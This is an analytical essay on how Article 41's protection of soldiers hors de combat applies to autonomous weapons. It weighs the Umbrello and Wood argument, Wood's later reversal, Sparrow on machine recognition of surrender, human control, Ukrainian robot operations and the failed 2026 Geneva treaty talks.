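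The moral debate about "naked soldiers" addresses many of the same questions. Restrepo would spare a soldier caught bathing, while Zając would not. Goodman goes further than Restrepo on the law. In another of his examples, special forces find a commander in the shower with his back to them, and Goodman says shooting him might be unlawful because they could easily seize him.

Umbrello and Wood acknowledge that arguments for sparing naked soldiers are similar to their own. They distinguish their argument from these partly because these seem to them much less sensitive to context. Restrepo's bather deserves to be spared because of the state he is in, whoever finds him, whereas the Iraqis in Tanker are out of combat because they encounter tanks, and would not be if they encountered infantry.

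The two positions differ, but they have similar implications. A naked man fifty meters from a patrol armed with rifles cannot harm anyone, so the powerlessness test appears to protect him too. Umbrello and Wood could answer that he will fight again once he is dressed, but the Iraqis will also fight again once the tanks have gone. In their appendix, they accept that Zając's arguments would apply to their own case "with very minor adjustments". His 2022 essay against Restrepo can therefore also be read as an objection to the 2021 paper.

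### Wood's change of position

In December 2025 Wood himself rejected the wide reading, in note 19 of *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. The note does not mention the 2021 paper. It first sets out the view that people can be in the enemy's power without having been detained, and quotes the same sentence about the defenseless adversary. Wood calls this position "arguably incorrect". He argues that no enemy is truly defenseless unless incapacitated or "already in one's power (that is, detained)", because an unarmed person can still kill. He also argues, contrary to the Commentary, that no amount of firepower can force an enemy to stop fighting, because the enemy can choose to continue even when it means certain death.

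This is a clear reversal, despite the "arguably". In 2021, Wood and Umbrello tried to preserve the Commentary's sentence by changing a word. In the 2025 article, Wood gives up both that sentence and the wide meaning of "in the power" that the powerlessness test depends on. Umbrello did not co-write the article, so the change of position can be attributed only to Wood.

Wood's reason is weaker than his conclusion. A prisoner can also decide to attack his guard, but Article 41 protects him until he does, so the freedom to go on fighting cannot by itself show that a person is still in combat. Wood's reason also does not directly answer the 2021 argument. Umbrello and Wood never denied that the Iraqis could keep firing, only that it would make any difference to the tanks. If surrender, detention and incapacity are the only ways to become hors de combat, the man surrounded by rifles who refuses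 to surrender is a lawful target, which is hard to accept. Schmitt's "effectively captured" standard avoids that result but still leaves most outmatched soldiers open to attack.

Note 19 removes protection from everyone the 2021 paper would newly protect. The platoon in Tanker, the crews on the stranded train and the company in the hills are all healthy and free, and none has surrendered. The Iraqis would become hors de combat if they surrendered to the tankers, but they would then be protected against infantry as well. The attacks that Umbrello and Wood already allowed are still allowed, but for a simpler reason. The Iraqis who meet tanks with an infantry escort are lawful targets because they are still free to fight, and it no longer matters whether they could hurt anyone nearby.

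## What weapons must recognize and what commanders must control

Umbrello and Wood use their reading of Article 41 to advise designers and commanders, and part of that advice is sound even if the reading is wrong. They conclude that no single standard for recognizing people hors de combat can suit every autonomous weapon. Enemies will often be able to shoot down a lightly armored drone but unable to damage a heavily armored ground vehicle, so each is likely to need its own standard. Even one model of weapon may need different rules on different days, so commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules during a deployment.

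### Taking a city and holding it

Their real-world example is Mosul, the city that Iraqi forces and their allies took back from the Islamic State group in 2017. Umbrello and Wood think that during the assault it is sensible to treat every enemy fighter as in combat, however badly outmatched, because a fighter who cannot hurt the attackers can still hurt the civilians around him. The only exceptions are the seriously wounded, the sick and those trying to surrender. Once the city has fallen, "arguably all persons" in it are in the power of the force that holds it, and many more people count as hors de combat. Districts may change hands from day to day. Commanders would then have to either keep rewriting the rules of engagement or write rules that depend on who controls an area.

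The example fits badly with the powerlessness test. A fighter hiding in a cellar with a rifle after the city has fallen can still kill a passing patrol or the family next door, so by that test he is still in combat. Umbrello and Wood seem to have moved to a different sense of "in the power", in which a force can impose its will on people. Even in that sense, the man in the cellar is hardly in anyone's power until someone finds him. The practical advice holds either way. An army that holds a city can often surround a suspect, call on him to come out, and wait. It can rarely do so during an assault, and its orders should reflect the difference.

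### Does a changing rule need a human?

Umbrello and Wood connect this advice to meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep non-arbitrary control over a weapon's use of force. They list six accounts of what that takes:

- careful preparation, using NATO's existing targeting procedures
- a human decision close to the time of the attack
- commanders with enough training to understand the weapon and take responsibility for it
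- designers and programmers who know their own moral role
- design requirements that make the weapon follow the relevant moral reasons and let investigators trace who is responsible
- responsibility shared across the whole military-industrial complex

They endorse none of these accounts, but they note that all six keep people involved in the decisions, and they say their own findings support this. Their demands are stricter than those of several of the accounts, though. Somebody needs a working link to the weapon, because a conscientious programmer, or a planner who approves a mission in advance, cannot change the rules when a district falls.

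The step from "no fixed rule" to "a human must be in control" is also weaker than it looks. The powerlessness test is a single rule that produces different results for a tank and a drone because the facts differ, just as every soldier applies the same instruction in Article 41 to the situation he faces. A machine that could determine whom the enemy could harm could apply the test everywhere without anyone adjusting it. It could also apply a rule that depends on who controls an area, as long as it had an up-to-date map.

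Umbrello and Wood base their case for human control on the limits of 2021 technology. They write that commanders should have the final say "given the current technical obstacles". Later they drop this qualification and write that control "must necessarily remain in the hands of commanders". AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, so an argument based on those limits gets weaker every year.

There are better reasons to keep a commander involved. One is that he has information the weapon lacks. Whether the company in the hills can hurt anybody may depend on whether a team of SEALs will drive past in an hour, and the drone can't take that into account unless someone sends it the information. This is a good argument for a data link, but software at headquarters could send the update as well as an officer could. Responsibility is a more durable reason. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*,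 Wood argues that weapons "execute processes" on behalf of the people who deploy them, and that the law places its obligations on those people. If he is right, somebody has to answer for the targeting rules however capable the weapon becomes, though this doesn't mean that person must be able to change the rules in mid-flight.

Changing a weapon's rules after launch requires contact with it, but one of the main attractions of autonomous weapons, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow points out in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), is that they can work where communications are unavailable or unreliable. Sparrow is objecting to proposals that a weapon should ask permission before every attack, but his point also applies to changing its rules. A commander who expects to lose contact can still set limits of area and time before launch, so that the weapon stops before its rules are badly out of date.

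### Recognizing surrender

Sparrow's main subject is surrender, and he writes about ethics rather than law. He accepts that machines may learn to pick out soldiers, for instance by looking for a human-sized heat source within half a meter of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Detecting that the same soldier has dropped his weapon, left cover and put his hands up is much harder, because the machine has to recognize what he is doing. Signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit. Sparrow concludes that recognizing surrender means recognizing intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and submit, to have others see this, and to make it so plain that overlooking it would be negligent.

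Troops might also feign surrender to gain an advantage, which is a form of perfidy and forbidden by law. They could easily fool a weapon that was unable to detect this by putting their hands up when it arrived and going back to fighting when it left. Sparrow adds in a footnote that a weapon that cannot take prisoners leaves the people who surrender to it where they are. If no human unit is close enough to collect them, he thinks they may rightly take up arms again after a reasonable time. Armies that know this might come to suspect that every surrender to a machine is a trick.

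Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. Every unit could carry a radio beacon that signals surrender, but insurgents are unlikely to have one, and soldiers who lost theirs could not surrender. A weapon could fire only at people who are themselves firing, but people would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. Sparrow has the most hope for confining autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is easy to see. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically reverses the turret, opens the hatches and climbs out, and a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Infantry in cities or jungle are the hardest case, and infantry are also the people most at risk in the 2021 paper's examples.

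The time between launch and impact matters, as does the quality of the sensors. An American Mk 48 torpedo may run for up to forty minutes, and the target could surrender in the meantime. If the crew had checked for surrender before firing, Sparrow would call the sinking a tragedy but not a war crime. He describes such weapons as being on a "tight leash". An underwater drone ordered to attack all military shipping in a wide area is on a "long leash", since no human has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered.

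Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a weapon fails to recognize one surrender in ten. If one target in a thousand surrenders between launch and impact, the weapon will wrongly attack about one target in 10,000. If it loiters for days over a collapsing front, where one target in twenty has surrendered by the time the weapon reaches them, the figure rises to one in 200, even though the weapon recognizes surrender just as reliably.

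Even a low figure might not be enough. Sparrow suggests that the attacker may owe reasonable precautions to the particular person whose life is at stake, in which case a good average would not fulfill the duty. He also suggests that sending out a weapon to which nobody can effectively surrender may come close to ordering that no quarter be given, meaning that no one is to be left alive. That depends on whether armies must protect the opportunity to surrender or only refrain from deliberately denying it, which he leaves open.

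Wood argues that a weapon need not read minds. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so that person must make his intention clear, and the attacker need not guess at it. The recognized signals also come with acts that make the person less able to fight, such as laying down his weapon.

Wood is right about the law, and this resolves most of the worry about fake surrenders. A weapon could treat anyone who gives the signal as protected until he commits a hostile act, which is roughly how Article 41 already works. Some enemies would exploit this, as they sometimes do against human soldiers. But people can surrender clearly without using a standard signal. A man with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, and a squad without a white flag may wave a shirt. Any soldier would understand them, so they "should be recognized" as surrendering even if the weapon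 was not trained to recognize the gesture.

Wood also writes that machines can reliably recognize the standard gestures and that some existing weapons already do. His evidence is thin. In a note, he cites two publications from 2015 on South Korean sentry guns, but he says only that the guns are "claimed" to call on people to surrender and to recognize several signs of it. This claim includes no error rate, and recognizing surrender is easier for a gun covering one stretch of ground than for a drone over a battlefield.

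None of this makes the task impossible. Sparrow expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades, which now looks too pessimistic given how much computer vision has improved since 2015. But a convincing test would have to include smoke, darkness, and groups in which some people surrender while others keep fighting. It would also need to report how often the weapon fires on people who have surrendered and how often it spares people who have not, because a weapon that never fired would make no errors of the first kind. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether using a new weapon would be illegal, so they already have a reason to collect these figures.

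### Recognizing the wounded

Incapacity is in some ways harder to recognize than surrender, because an unconscious man gives no signal. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench with aircrew supporting them from above. The infantry can hear screams and look at a man before shooting him, so they are legally expected to notice that he is helpless. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench has almost no chance of noticing and is not at fault for failing to. Wood bases this on the Rendulic Rule, named after a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. Under the rule, commanders and soldiers are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided.

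Wood's later article gives the idea of a separate standard for each weapon a better foundation than it had in 2021. Umbrello and Wood argued then that an enemy's status could change with the weapon he faced. In the later article, a wounded man's status is the same for everyone, but attackers differ in how much they can reasonably be expected to notice, given their distance and sensors. The argument no longer needs the powerlessness test, which Wood's note 19 undermines anyway.

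It may require more of small drones than Wood suggests. A quadcopter hovering ten meters above a trench with a good camera is in much the same position as the infantryman, and should presumably meet a similar standard. A pilot's ignorance comes from speed and altitude, whereas a drone may fail to recognize that someone is hors de combat because somebody chose a cheap camera or left out the software. Wood says that a system's limitations restrict where an army may use it and are no excuse. Similarly, the judge advocate in the Ruchteschell trial would not let an attacker rely on ignorance that he had recklessly caused.

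Wood treats the ban on denying quarter as a minimum requirement. He writes in a note that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful, because its user would be fighting on the basis that nobody survives. Autonomous weapons therefore need at least a basic means of recognizing people hors de combat, or commanders must use them in a way that makes such recognition unnecessary. His example of such use is a single strike, after which the weapon cannot go on to kill the people it has wounded.

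One of Wood's cases seems to fall below this minimum. In Urban HQ, an army can either bomb an enemy headquarters in a city or send in a small armed quadcopter that recognizes uniforms very reliably. The bomb would kill everyone in the building, including five to ten civilians. The drone would probably kill only three to five civilians, so Wood argues that the law requires the army to choose it. But he also expects the drone to "kill every soldier inside". A soldier who is unconscious or has his hands up is still in uniform. The bomb gives nobody time to surrender, but the drone shoots people one after another, so those in the last room may well have surrendered before it reaches them. Wood uses the case to make a point about civilians and does not discuss these soldiers. By the standard in his note, the drone would have to be able to recognize them.

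His view of what counts as an attack makes this more pressing. If only people can attack, and they do so when they deploy the weapon, then nobody has made the soldier in the last room "the object of attack" after he surrendered. Article 41 would give little protection to anyone who surrendered after launch, and they would have to rely almost entirely on the ban on denying quarter. That would be a serious loss when a weapon may loiter for hours or days.

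### Prisoners taken with the help of robots

Russian soldiers have already surrendered during an operation in which robots played a large part. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report for CNN in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that Ukrainian forces in the Donbas dropped robots behind Russian lines and used armored personnel carriers full of explosives. Kyiv says the offensive, which it called Operation Vivaldi, led to the capture of more than 250 Russian soldiers.

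The ground robots in the operation were remote-controlled, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*, describes the Droid TW 12.7, an armed ground robot, the same way. If a Russian soldier raised his hands in front of one of these machines, the human operator had to see it and hold fire. The captures therefore do not show that a machine can recognize surrender. Robots were also not the only reason for the captures. In a Ukrainian army video, which nobody has been able to verify independently, prisoners say that their supplies had run out and that they had been eating bark and grass.

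The Ukrainian experience is more useful on Sparrow's other problem, that machines cannot take prisoners. The commander of the robot unit told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that his soldiers had captured enemy troops in an earlier, fully robotic assault with ground robots. A robot does not need to guard or feed prisoners if soldiers from its own side can collect them, but soldiers cannot do this for a drone far behind enemy lines.

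### Rules still under negotiation

In May 2021, the month Umbrello and Wood's paper appeared, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. It objected on ethical grounds to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, and it also wanted to uphold the legal protection of civilians and fighters hors de combat. Such a ban would avoid many of these problems, because it would cover both the drone over the company in the hills and the quadcopter in the headquarters, whatever the status of the people they target. Some autonomous weapons would still need to recognize surrender, because a weapon that targets tanks will sometimes encounter a crew climbing out with their hands up.

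States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the chair of one of the convention's committees had proposed treaty negotiations, with a draft protocol due by 2028. During the week, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. By the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

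Overnight talks in Geneva ended shortly before five on Saturday morning without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, blames Russian objections, while a Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the opponents. The conference instead asked states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations. Work on the text will continue until 2028, and the group of experts drafting it will recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

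The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The drafting will also proceed by consensus, so any state that opposed a binding treaty in November can block one again.
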